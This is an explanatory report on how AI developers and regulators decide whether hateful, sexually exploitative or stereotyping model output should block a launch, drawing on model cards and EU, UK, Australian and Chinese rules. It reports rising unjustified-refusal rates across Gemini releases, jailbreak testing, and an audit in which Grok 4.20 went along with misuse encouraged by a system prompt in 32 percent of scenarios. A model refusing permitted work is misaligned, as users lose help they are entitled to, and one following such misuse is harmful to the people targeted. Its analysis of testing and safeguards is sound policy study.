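# Release gates for generative models: when hate, exploitation and representation failures should block a launch

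## What a release gate is and what these three failures are

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request, or prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on these models. Before a company releases a new model to the public, its staff test the model and review the results. A release gate is a test or review that can stop the launch. A test is not a gate if nobody has to act on its result. If the model fails at a gate, the company holds it back, postpones it while engineers retrain it, or releases it without the part that failed, such as a chatbot that can describe photographs but not edit them.

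In American government guidance, the same idea appears as a "go/no-go" policy. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI from the US standards institute, recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for approving a deployment and plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk.

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, some of whom fed it slurs, and within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it down after about sixteen hours. The company had tested Tay beforehand, but Peter Lee, the vice president who apologised, wrote that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse and overlooked this one. More formal gates came years later. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart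 and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind tested its first Gemini models. It separates the tests that help engineers improve a model from the tests that inform the decision to release it, a division Google's documents still use.

### From content policy to monitoring

The work starts with a content policy, the developer's written rules on what the model must not produce. Staff write it by thinking through how a new ability could hurt someone and by drawing on incidents with models already in use. Testers can mark an answer as a violation only if it breaks a written rule, so any harm the policy leaves out is also missed in every later step.

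Engineers run development evaluations while the model is still in training. Google's advice to outside developers describes these as checks on how well a model meets its launch criteria, often using sets of prompts that each target one policy. Some prompts ask outright for forbidden material. Others ask for nothing forbidden but make a bad answer likely, for instance because they mention an ethnic or religious group. The usual score is the violation rate, the share of test prompts that produce an output that breaks the policy. People cannot read all the answers fast enough to keep up with development, so developers often use an autograder, a model that judges whether another model's output breaks the policy. The teams that tested Gemini Ultra used classifiers that imitated human raters.

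A model that refused everything would score perfectly on violation rate alone. Developers therefore also count over-refusals, which are refusals of requests that the policy allows, such as a history student's question about what Nazi propaganda claimed.

The developer still has to turn the rate into a pass or a fail. An absolute threshold is a fixed standard that the model must meet regardless of how earlier models did. A non-regression test requires only that the new model do no worse than the one it replaces. This is less demanding, because the new model can pass despite a weakness it shares with the old one.

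Prepared prompts find the failures that somebody thought of in advance. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail before release, and human red teamers can change their approach as the model answers. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) counts more than 350 such exercises in 2025 by one internal group, the Content Adversarial Red Team. Red teaming suits egregious failures, meaning violations serious enough to matter even if they happen once. A sexual image of a child is such a failure, even if the model's thousands of other pictures are harmless.

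People outside the development team run the assurance evaluation near the end of training to inform the release decision. Weidinger and colleagues call it "arm's-length" testing, meaning that the developers never see the prompts. If they did, the prompts could end up in the training data, and the model would learn to pass the test without becoming safer in general. For the same reason, testers at Google pass only high-level findings back to the engineers. The testers usually still work for the company, though developers also invite independent experts to test some models before launch.

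Engineers meanwhile build the safeguard stack, which consists of refusals the model learns in training, input filters that screen what users send, and output filters that screen what the model produces. Reviewers then weigh the evidence. Sign-off is a named person or body's recorded decision that the model may be released. At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review makes that decision for models. Many developers publish a system card, or model card, that describes the tests and safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several dozen, the newest from November 2026.

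After sign-off, the developer can stage the rollout by releasing the model to progressively larger groups or adding functions over time. Google, for example, phases its expansion by language and region so that staff have time to check each one. Monitoring continues for as long as the product runs, through user reports, logs and automated detection of misuse.

Real projects move back and forth between these steps. A red team's finding can send the model back to training, and an unforeseen case can force a change to the policy. Weidinger and colleagues explain this repetition by the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that people understand a technology's harms best once it is in wide use, when it is hardest to change. A gate just before release is a compromise between testing during training, when the results can still shape the model but reveal little about real use, and testing after launch,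 when they reveal much more but come late.

### Hate, sexual exploitation and representational harm

Hateful output attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a sexual orientation. For example, a chatbot asked for a short essay on immigration might call the people of one nationality vermin. This may hurt a user of that nationality who was only doing her homework. If the user wanted the text and posts it, it harms the group and any members who see it. NIST adds that such language may contribute to later violence, which would endanger people who never saw the text.

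Sexual exploitation covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including AI-generated material where the law covers it, and non-consensual intimate images (NCII), including fabricated sexual images of real people. For example, an image editor might take a photograph of a colleague and return a picture of her naked. The victim is a third party who may never have heard of the product. NIST reports that NCII disproportionately affects women and sexual minorities, with consequences that include suicidal thoughts. A sexual image of a child who does not exist also does harm, because investigators may spend time on it that they need for finding real victims.

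The user in these cases got what he asked for, so he will not complain, and a developer who judged the product by user satisfaction would count the exchange as a success. A gate against exploitation therefore has to protect people outside the conversation. It has to do so before launch because the victim often learns of the picture only after it has spread.

Representational harm comes from stereotyping a social group, demeaning it or leaving it out. NIST's example is image models that show too few women, members of racial minorities and people with disabilities when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers or judges. The harm is mostly to the group, but individual users can feel it too, because some image models have had trouble producing a picture that departs from the stereotype even when explicitly asked to.

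A representation failure may not be visible in any single picture. A portrait of a male judge breaks no sensible rule, and the problem appears only when someone counts a few hundred portraits and compares the share of men with what it should have been. The right share could depend on the profession as it is, the population, or something else. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that when the harm is a disparity between groups, people can reasonably disagree about the baseline. It avoids the problem by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than if there had been no AI system. That is a sound way to pick clear cases, but it leaves many arguable ones unresolved.

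The three failures overlap. NIST classes stereotyping content as hateful content and notes that its spread makes representational harm worse. A fabricated nude of a politician, made to humiliate her as a woman, is NCII and could also count as hate or harassment. A developer has to decide which rule such an output breaks, at least so that the right team reviews it.

### The bare model and the product around it

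Testers can run their prompts on the model alone or on the finished product with its safeguards, and the results can be very different. Suppose a model breaks the hate policy on 20 of 1,000 test prompts, a violation rate of 2 percent. Engineers then add an output filter with 90 percent recall, meaning that it catches 90 percent of violating outputs. The filter stops 18 of the 20, and the product's violation rate is 0.2 percent. This result holds only if the filter works as well on this model's violations as on the examples used to measure its recall, and attackers look for outputs that the filter is more likely to miss.

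The model matters as well as the product, because one model goes into many products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists six channels for that model, including a consumer app, a search feature, a coding tool and an interface through which other companies build their own products. Test results from the consumer app, with its filters, are weak evidence of how another company's product will behave with the same model. Tests with the developer's filters are least informative for open models, because anyone can download the files and run the model without those filters. The public then gets something close to the bare model.

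A model that passes its own tests can still cause harm in a product, because a new function, such as editing a user's photographs, can create risks that those tests didn't cover. Google therefore reviews model launches and application launches separately, and divides its safeguards the same way. Some are trained "in" the model. Others are "out-of-model", such as filters and extra instructions that the product adds under certain conditions.

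### Content policy gates and frontier capability gates

Developers' published promises not to release dangerous models usually concern dangers other than these three failures. The promises appear in frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The recurring dangers are help with biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research. Two frameworks are partial exceptions. Cohere's names child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA's names unlawful discrimination at scale. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a deployment, but Cohere's and NVIDIA's do not, so no framework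 both names one of the three failures and specifies when that failure would block a launch.

This is less negligent than it sounds, because the two kinds of gate test different things. A frontier gate tests what a model is able to do. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and testers try to find the most the model can do. A test of ability would reveal little about hate, because any fluent model can write a slur. Developers need to know whether the product does so, how often and for whom, and they address that behaviour in the content policy.

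The Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025 reports on both gates, in separate sections. Under "Frontier Safety" come weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and, as an exploratory item, misalignment. Under "Ethics and Content Safety" the company lists six kinds of content that its policies aim to prevent:

- child sexual abuse material and exploitation
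- hate speech, for example dehumanising members of protected groups
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide
- harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus

The card also mentions launch thresholds for child safety but doesn't give the figures. Google DeepMind's August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), has the same division. The frontier side gets far more space in public documents. The frontier safety chapter in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) takes up at least eighty pages.

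Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2024 against separating the two fields. They counted child safety and representational bias among "established harms" and AI-assisted bioweapons among "emerging risks", and found that testers of both needed much the same methods and infrastructure. They were probably right about the methods, since an independent test with secret prompts is as useful for detecting hate as for detecting weapons advice. The division matters more for what a company has committed to do when a test goes badly, and the frontier frameworks are much more explicit about those commitments.

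Of the three failures, representational harm is the least covered by the list of six rules. Child sexual exploitation and hate each have their own entry. NCII does not, though it would presumably fall under sexually explicit content or harassment. The list omits stereotyping and under-representation, whereas Weidinger and colleagues had named "fairness and inclusion" among the areas that the rules for Gemini Ultra covered. Google DeepMind's red teams do look at some issues beyond the strict policies, and skewed portrayal may be one of them. But a set of portraits in which every judge is a man would break none of the six rules, so a reviewer who wanted to delay the launch over it would need other grounds.

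## Sorting failures into those that block a launch and those that do not

A developer that finds a failure in testing can respond in three ways. It can set an absolute threshold and refuse to launch until the model meets it. It can run a non-regression test and, if the new model does worse than the old one, block the launch or order a fix. Or it can record the figure, perhaps publish it, and launch anyway. Companies seldom explain why they choose one response over another for a given failure, but their system cards show some of their choices. Google's are the easiest to follow because successive cards use nearly the same wording and the same tests.

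### Three treatments in Google's model cards

Child safety gets the absolute threshold. In the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that the model "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety, which expert teams had developed. The word "required" implies that a model that missed them would not have launched. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) all contain the same sentence with the model's name changed, and so does the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. (Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line of models.)

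None of the five cards reports the value of a threshold, how many prompts the testers used, or whether any earlier version of a model failed. Google has to keep the prompts secret because abusers could reuse them, but publishing a pass mark, such as one violation in ten thousand attempts, would help nobody break the model. Google may fear that any figure above zero would look like an admission that it tolerates some child abuse material, although no finite test can establish a rate of exactly zero.

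For its content policies in general, Google compares the new model with its predecessor. The table gives the changes in percentage points on four automated tests. A plus sign means the new model did worse.

| New model | Compared with | Text answers | Answers in several languages | Answers about images | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
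| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +1.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro was much safer than its predecessor on text but 3.1 points worse on image-to-text safety, which concerns written answers to prompts that include a picture. Google DeepMind still launched it, and said that staff had reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious.

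If the autograder flagged acceptable answers, the model may not have got worse. If the answers did break the policy but only mildly, the model got worse and somebody decided that was acceptable for users. Google doesn't publish how many flagged answers fall into each group, so the 3.1-point rise could be mostly measurement error or mostly real. It doesn't publish the underlying rates either, and a rise from 1 percent to 4.1 percent would be far more alarming than a rise from 30 percent to 33.1 percent.

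When a score gets worse at Google, people read the answers, and the launch presumably stops only if they find something egregious. The cards don't define "egregious". They give dehumanising members of protected groups as an example of hate speech, but a reader can't tell whether one such answer would be enough to stop the launch.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google DeepMind released in September 2026, had the largest regression in the table, scoring 5.4 points worse across languages. The company called this a slight regression and said human red teamers had found its safety similar to or better than that of Gemini 3.7 Flash. The regression almost exactly cancels the improvement that Gemini 3.6 Flash had brought two months earlier. Unjustified refusals rose with every release. No single Flash model added more than 1.1 points, but four in a row added about 3. Google warns that it keeps revising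 the tests and that scores from different cards are not directly comparable, so these sums are rough. They still illustrate how a model can drift far while passing every comparison with its immediate predecessor. One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed reference. Google's red teamers do this for issues outside the strict policies, and they used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reference for all four Flash models.

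Tone, which measures how objectively the model words a refusal, is the clearest example of a figure that Google only reports. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 3.31 points on tone, and Google DeepMind simply noted that the loss did not affect the model's overall safety.

Safety reports protect people only if they are published on time. In July 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on major new models, including their effects on fairness and bias. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and that critics called this a breach of the promise. A few weeks later Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on Google's safety tests. The OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classed the case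 as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm. Google was then planning to open Gemini to children under 13 with parental controls. Comparing a model with its predecessor does not account for such a change in audience, since the same score may be tolerable for adults but not for ten-year-olds.

### How other developers' cards compare

OpenAI also measures most content failures against an earlier model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it tested the model on difficult conversations drawn from real use, many of which earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in everyday traffic. It ran these tests without the product's filters to check that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". OpenAI does not give a numerical value for this bar, but it reports that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6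 Sol, across all the safety evaluations.

On prompts that combined text with an image, Astra scored worse on hate, which fits "as well as" only if the phrase is read generously. OpenAI set the drop aside as not statistically significant. Google argued that the extra violations in a similar result were minor or mistaken, while OpenAI argued that there might not be any extra violations. That is reasonable for a small difference, but in a test with few prompts, even quite a large difference can be statistically insignificant.

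In its summary of the launch, OpenAI calls only alignment evaluations "blocking". These test whether the model stays within the limits that people set for it. Astra had to go through them before most of OpenAI's staff could use it as a coding agent, and the company paused internal work that did not comply with the new safeguards. OpenAI can therefore describe a gate clearly when it has one, so the vague term "safety bar" is probably not just loose wording.

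xAI publishes actual violation rates, which Google does not. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company reports a rate of 0.00 on several thousand forbidden requests in six languages, rising to 0.02 at most when testers added jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get round a refusal. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) shows that this standard test includes requests for help with creating or distributing CSAM. But xAI pools all the categories into one figure and rounds it to two decimal places. If the set held 3,000 prompts, 14 violations would still round to 0.00, and all 14 could concern children. A single violation rate for everything is close to useless for spotting egregious failures.

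The Grok 4.20 card also reports a regression that did not stop the launch. In an automated audit, testers gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer of a product built on it) that encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 went along with the misuse in 32 percent of these scenarios, compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to the model having become better at following system prompts. It judged overall that the model, with safeguards, posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. On the company's website, Grok 4.20 can also use a separate image generator, Grok Imagine, but the card includes no tests of the images.

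| Developer and model | Harms tested | Pass mark named? | Value public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Child safety; content policies generally, including hate | For child safety only | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Several categories, including hate in prompts with images and sexual content for users under 18 | A "safety bar" | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Requests that break the safety policy, including CSAM, in one pooled score | No | No pass mark, but the violation rates are public |

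Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered child safety and bias but gave no numerical pass mark for either.

Cards for image and video models vary more in what they report. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, the image generator matched or outperformed Imagen 3 in development tests for hate and sexualisation, and its assurance evaluations covered child safety and representation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card for a model that makes and edits video, describes the kinds of safety tests staff ran but includes no results.

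In its 2024 profile on generative AI, NIST recommends minimum thresholds for organisations to review as part of a go/no-go decision, but gives no numbers. It also asks organisations to consider obscene and discriminatory output, possible malicious use, and whether a system affects some groups more than others when they sort systems into tiers of risk. Hate, exploitation and representation failures all fit somewhere in that list, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide which ones should block a launch.

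NIST wrote the profile under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for NIST to revise the wider risk framework behind the profile and remove its references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. Neither step withdrew the profile, but they made it weaker support for delaying a launch over representation failures.

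### Reasons to block

CSAM is the easy case because every common reason for blocking a launch applies to it. Looking at cases where only one or two of those reasons apply helps show how strongly each one supports blocking on its own.

Many countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, and the company itself may be liable. But illegality alone can't determine whether a failure blocks a launch. Chatbots also make false and damaging statements about living people, some of which would be unlawful to publish, and no developer holds a model back until it never makes them. Abuse images are illegal whoever sees them and whatever the user does next, whereas a libellous paragraph does its legal damage when somebody passes it on. Illegality is therefore a strong reason to block when the output is unlawful in itself, and a much weaker one when its illegality depends on later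 use. Laws also vary by country. Germany punishes Holocaust denial that American law protects, so a developer that launches in both countries has to choose whose law sets the threshold or build two versions of the product.

The law can also be too narrow a guide. xAI trains Grok to refuse requests that show "a clear intent to violate the law". That rule alone would probably not bar Grok from writing a racist essay for an American to publish on a lawful website.

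Another reason to block a launch is that some harm cannot be undone. A fabricated nude of a pupil can reach every phone in her school in an afternoon, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Software companies normally release a product and fix it after users complain. That works for a crashing app, but the pupil has permanently lost her privacy by the time anyone complains. Most harms are permanent to some degree, since a person who has read a slur can't unread it. Permanence therefore counts heavily only when the harm is also severe, and people judge severity differently.

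The pupil also never chose to use the product. A user whom a chatbot insults can close the window, and the company can fairly say that he accepted a few risks in return for a useful tool. The pupil bears a risk she never accepted, while the company and its customers get all the benefits. This is a good argument against letting the company alone decide how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't justify zero tolerance. Cars kill pedestrians who never chose to drive, and governments respond with speed limits and brake standards rather than a ban on cars.

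A model with a very low failure rate can still cause many failures if enough people use it. If it receives 100 million requests a day and one in 100,000 leads to a serious violation, there will be 1,000 serious violations a day, even though the model would look almost perfect in a test of a few thousand prompts. Similarly, if its safeguards wrongly refuse 1 percent of those requests, they block a million a day that the policy allows. Scale gives a developer reason to measure both errors carefully, but which one to worry about more depends on how bad each violation is.

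The last reason to block a launch is that nobody may be able to repair the fault or compensate the victim afterwards. This depends as much on how the company releases the model as on what the model produces. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add a filter the day it discovers a fault, but a company that has let people download the model can't recall the copies. The same failure could therefore justify blocking an open model but only require a quick repair to a hosted one. Even a hosted model can be repaired only if someone reports the fault, and a user who wanted the harmful picture won't report it. The victim may not know which product made the picture or who asked for it, in which case she has nobody to sue.

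### Reasons not to block

The most obvious drawback of a strict gate is the loss of legitimate uses. In a post on Google's developer forum about the image model *Nano Banana Pro*, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear business complained that its safety filter had begun to reject ordinary product pictures, which the tool had previously let the user make without a photo shoot. This is a single complaint from someone with a commercial interest, but it is the kind one would expect about a filter against sexual images, because a catalogue picture of a woman in a nightdress resembles the pictures the filter is meant to stop. Although CSAM itself has no legitimate use, a strict gate against it can also block many legitimate uses on related subjects, including medical teaching and advice for parents.

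Blocking a whole model has even greater drawbacks. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash mainly for software engineering and office work. If it had held the model back over the multilingual regression, programmers would have lost a better tool because of a fault many would never encounter. But the people who do encounter it write in languages other than English, and a better coding tool may not make up for it.

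A developer can often avoid this choice by withholding one function. Google DeepMind released Gemini Omni Flash in May 2026 but restricted its ability to change what a person appears to say in a video while the company worked out how to offer that safely. When a company can withhold one function and release the rest, the argument that a gate prevents valuable uses is much weaker. That argument is strongest against gates on failures that can occur in any of a model's functions, as hate can, because there is no single function to remove.

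Restricting expression is a more serious worry for hate than for exploitation, because novelists write racist characters, historians quote propaganda, and moderators need examples of abuse. A launch gate can restrict this work indirectly, since engineers who must get a violation rate below a fixed line can easily do so by making the model refuse more. Google's figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Gemini 3 Pro cut text violations by 10.4 points while its unjustified refusals rose by 3.7, but refusals also rose in September 2026, when safety across languages got worse. A developer can guard against the problem by making over-refusal part of the same gate.

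A threshold also needs an agreed definition of what it counts. Two careful people can disagree about whether a harsh paragraph on a religion attacks its doctrines or its believers. Depending on which reading a developer adopts, the measured rate of hate may double without any change in the model. Whoever writes the instructions for the raters therefore makes much of the decision about whether the model passes. Child exploitation also has doubtful cases, such as drawings, written fiction and adults who look young, but unlike hate, it has a large core of cases that hardly anyone disputes.

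Developers sometimes argue that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same capabilities elsewhere. For example, xAI found that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the most capable existing models at hacking and concluded that it did not substantially increase the danger. Applied to sexual images, the argument would be that another model changes nothing because free programs for making fake nudes already exist.

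The argument that people can already get the same material from other tools is unconvincing for two reasons. Many people who would never find, install and configure a program might press a button in an app already on their phone. Also, every developer can make the same argument by pointing at the others, and if all of them accept it, the least careful company sets the standard for the industry. The argument is stronger for hateful text, because anyone can write a slur unaided, but a model can still add something, such as a thousand differently worded messages to a thousand people.

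### From exploitation to hate and representation

Most of the case against CSAM also applies to NCII. The victim is a real person who never consented, the copies are permanent, and the image has no legitimate use that could outweigh the harm to her. The same image could be lawful if its subject had asked for it, but a model can't reliably tell whether she did, which is a reason to refuse sexual images of identifiable people altogether. Refusing would be a minor inconvenience to a few consenting adults. An absolute threshold seems right here too, although the cards from Google, OpenAI and xAI don't include one.

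Whether hateful output should block a launch depends largely on whether the user asked for it. When a student asks for help with a homework essay and the model calls a nationality vermin, there is almost no reason not to block. Preventing such output takes nothing from the student and doesn't restrict free expression, because nobody was trying to express the hate. The output clearly meets the definition of hate, and the existence of other hateful tools is irrelevant because the student wasn't looking for one. The reasons for blocking are weaker than for exploitation, because the harm is usually smaller and the company can repair a hosted model. But because the reasons against blocking are so weak, an absolute threshold for unprompted, dehumanising hate would be easy to justify.

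Whether hateful text should block a launch is a much closer call when the user wanted it. As with exploitation, the people it targets are outside the conversation, and a model can produce it in bulk. But people disagree about what counts as hateful, novelists and historians have legitimate uses for such text, and it is easy to write by hand. A non-regression test followed by human review, roughly what Google does, is defensible for most of this category. Incitement to violence against a particular group or person is an exception, because the possible harm is severe and permanent and a writer who is refused loses little of value.

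Very little of the case for blocking a launch applies to the average skew in a model's portraits. The pictures are lawful in most places and have no particular victim, and a developer can correct the balance later. Scale does apply, and more strongly than it does to exploitation, because the harm exists only across many pictures. But scale is the weakest reason for blocking a launch on its own.

A non-regression test, which asks only whether the new model is worse, avoids the argument over the right baseline only in extreme cases. If the share of men among the judges a model generates rises from 95 percent to 99, nearly everyone would call that worse. But whether a fall from 60 percent to 45 is progress depends on the baseline.

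Some failures of representation can be judged without a baseline, and a developer could reasonably block a launch over them. If a user asks for a picture of a Black woman who is a surgeon and the model keeps producing a white man, it has failed to follow the request. If a model draws people of one ethnicity as criminals when the prompt mentions no crime, the fault is clear without population statistics. For average skew across many images, publishing the counts may do more good than setting a pass mark. Outsiders could then apply their own baseline and argue about it in public, which they can't do if the company reports only whether its score is better or worse than last time.

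## What the law requires before a launch

A developer can set its own thresholds only where the law allows it. Much of the law on harmful content leaves developers this freedom because it applies after someone has been hurt. The police charge the person who made the image, or a platform has to delete it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) within 48 hours. Quick removal helps the victim but doesn't require the image model's developer to test anything.

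Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for fake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material, 46 of them women, and found manipulated sexual images of eight women still online. They blame European rules that apply only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images.

Some laws apply before launch. The European Union now forbids companies from releasing certain systems without adequate safeguards. It also requires the largest platforms to assess risks before they add important features, and Britain and Australia have comparable rules. China sets numerical pass marks. American federal law has no such requirements.

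### The European ban on systems that make abuse images

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers releasing or using such a system, but not developing one, so a company can break the law at launch, before any victim comes forward.

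A system falls under the ban if its purpose is to make such material, as with "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs. An ordinary image generator can fall under it too, if all of the following are true:

- its design or abilities make such output reasonably foreseeable
- users can reproduce the output without significant technical modification
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report

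The regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, explain what "adequate" means. The safeguards must match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output, and account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. The examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints.

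This test sets no numerical threshold, and "sufficiently" leaves a lot open. But the reference to the state of the art is useful because it makes the best current practice the point of comparison, so a developer can't defend weak filters by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones. The standard also rises as filters improve, so safeguards that were adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate two years later.

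The word "reproducible" makes the ban narrower than a zero-tolerance policy. Suppose a model produces one sexual image of a child in 100,000 attempts, and testers can't reproduce it. A strict developer would hold the model back, but the ban probably wouldn't apply on that evidence alone. If the same request worked one time in fifty, a user could get the image within minutes, and a regulator would have good grounds to call the result reproducible. The law sets no threshold between those two rates. The Commission's draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

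The ban on NCII is also narrower than the content policy a careful developer might write. It covers realistic depictions, including audio, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover cartoons, unidentifiable people, or partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent is therefore outside the ban, even if it humiliates her.

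Consent makes an intimate image lawful under these rules only if it is explicit and specific to that image. A company that sells a tool for making such images must be able to collect proof of consent from the person depicted, which a general chatbot has no practical way to do.

The law is harder to apply to open models. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it on abuse images has presumably made a significant technical modification, but someone who only switches off a separate filter program may not have. According to the recitals, which mention open-source releases, what a company can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open models explicitly.

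The amendment doesn't prescribe a particular document for these bans, but a company that has to show its safeguards "demonstrably" work will need evidence from before the launch. This includes test results, a description of each filter and the reasons for thinking the safeguards as a whole matched current practice. The company will also need a log of reported misuse and how staff responded. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, can order the companies it supervises to explain their systems and keep relevant documents. Under the recitals, red teaming to check compliance can be exempt from the CSAM ban, but only where national law provides the defence.

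Nobody has to approve the file before launch. National authorities and the AI Office investigate afterwards, and victims and organisations can complain or go to court. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The threat is serious for a company with European revenue and a reputation to protect, but it has had less visible effect on the apps that prompted the ban. A day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, and many of these sites operate from outside Europe. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services,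 an approach that may work better than pursuing each site.

### Risk assessments before a new function

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess their risks every year and before they deploy a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which include illegal content, discrimination, gender-based violence and harm to children. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit each year, and keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years.

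As written, this requirement covers all three failures. A social network that adds an image generator may have to consider whether users will make NCII with it and whether its images demean an ethnic group. The Commission opened a case against X in January 2026 partly over whether the company had assessed the functions of its chatbot, Grok, before adding them. Under the 2026 amendment, officials also start from these assessments when they examine an AI system inside a very large platform.

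The Act requires an assessment but doesn't set a rate of stereotyping at which a launch must stop. A company could record that its generator stereotypes nurses as women, explain what it has done about it, and launch, although regulators can later challenge its reasoning or its measures. Because of the size limit, a start-up with a million users can release an image generator without assessing these risks, but the ban on systems that make abuse images still applies to it in full.

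Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is similar, but its duty to assess illegal content isn't limited to the largest services. The provider of any service within the Act's scope must assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to the service's design or operation, and must keep a written record. Illegal content includes CSAM, NCII and some hateful content, such as material that stirs up racial hatred. A stereotyped portrait isn't illegal, so the assessment doesn't cover it. The provider doesn't have to wait for Ofcom, the regulator, to approve the assessment.

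The British law's weak point is its scope. Parliament wrote it for search engines and services where users see each other's posts, so a chatbot that only talks to one person and doesn't search the web largely fell outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content.

An industry standard from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, addresses generative AI more directly. The standard, in force since December 2024, has a category for "high impact" generative AI services, meaning those that people could use to make the most serious kinds of prohibited material. Before making a material change to such a service, the provider must work out which safety features would best reduce that risk and build them in. It must also test its models regularly and fix the faults it finds. The standard targets material such as CSAM and terrorist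 propaganda, not skewed portraits or most hateful speech. It doesn't set a failure rate that should block a launch, so two careful providers could test for the same material and choose different limits.

### China's pass marks

China's current standard, which took effect in November 2025, does contain numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is formally a recommended standard, not a binding law. However, it supports the safety assessment and filing with the authorities that Chinese rules require from providers whose services are open to the public and could shape opinion. Regulators refer to such standards when they enforce the rules, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website.

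The Chinese standard lists 31 risks, including ethnic hatred, pornography, nine forms of discrimination, the unauthorised use of a person's likeness and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A provider must prepare three banks of test questions and update them at least monthly. The refusal figures in the table come from Tech Jack Solutions.

| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
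| Answers to questions likely to bring out one of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 questions | At least 95% of a sample of 300 refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 questions | At most 5% of a sample of 300 refused |

The last row makes over-refusal part of the gate. The test questions that the model should answer must cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnicity, history and gender, where a cautious developer would be most tempted to block too much.

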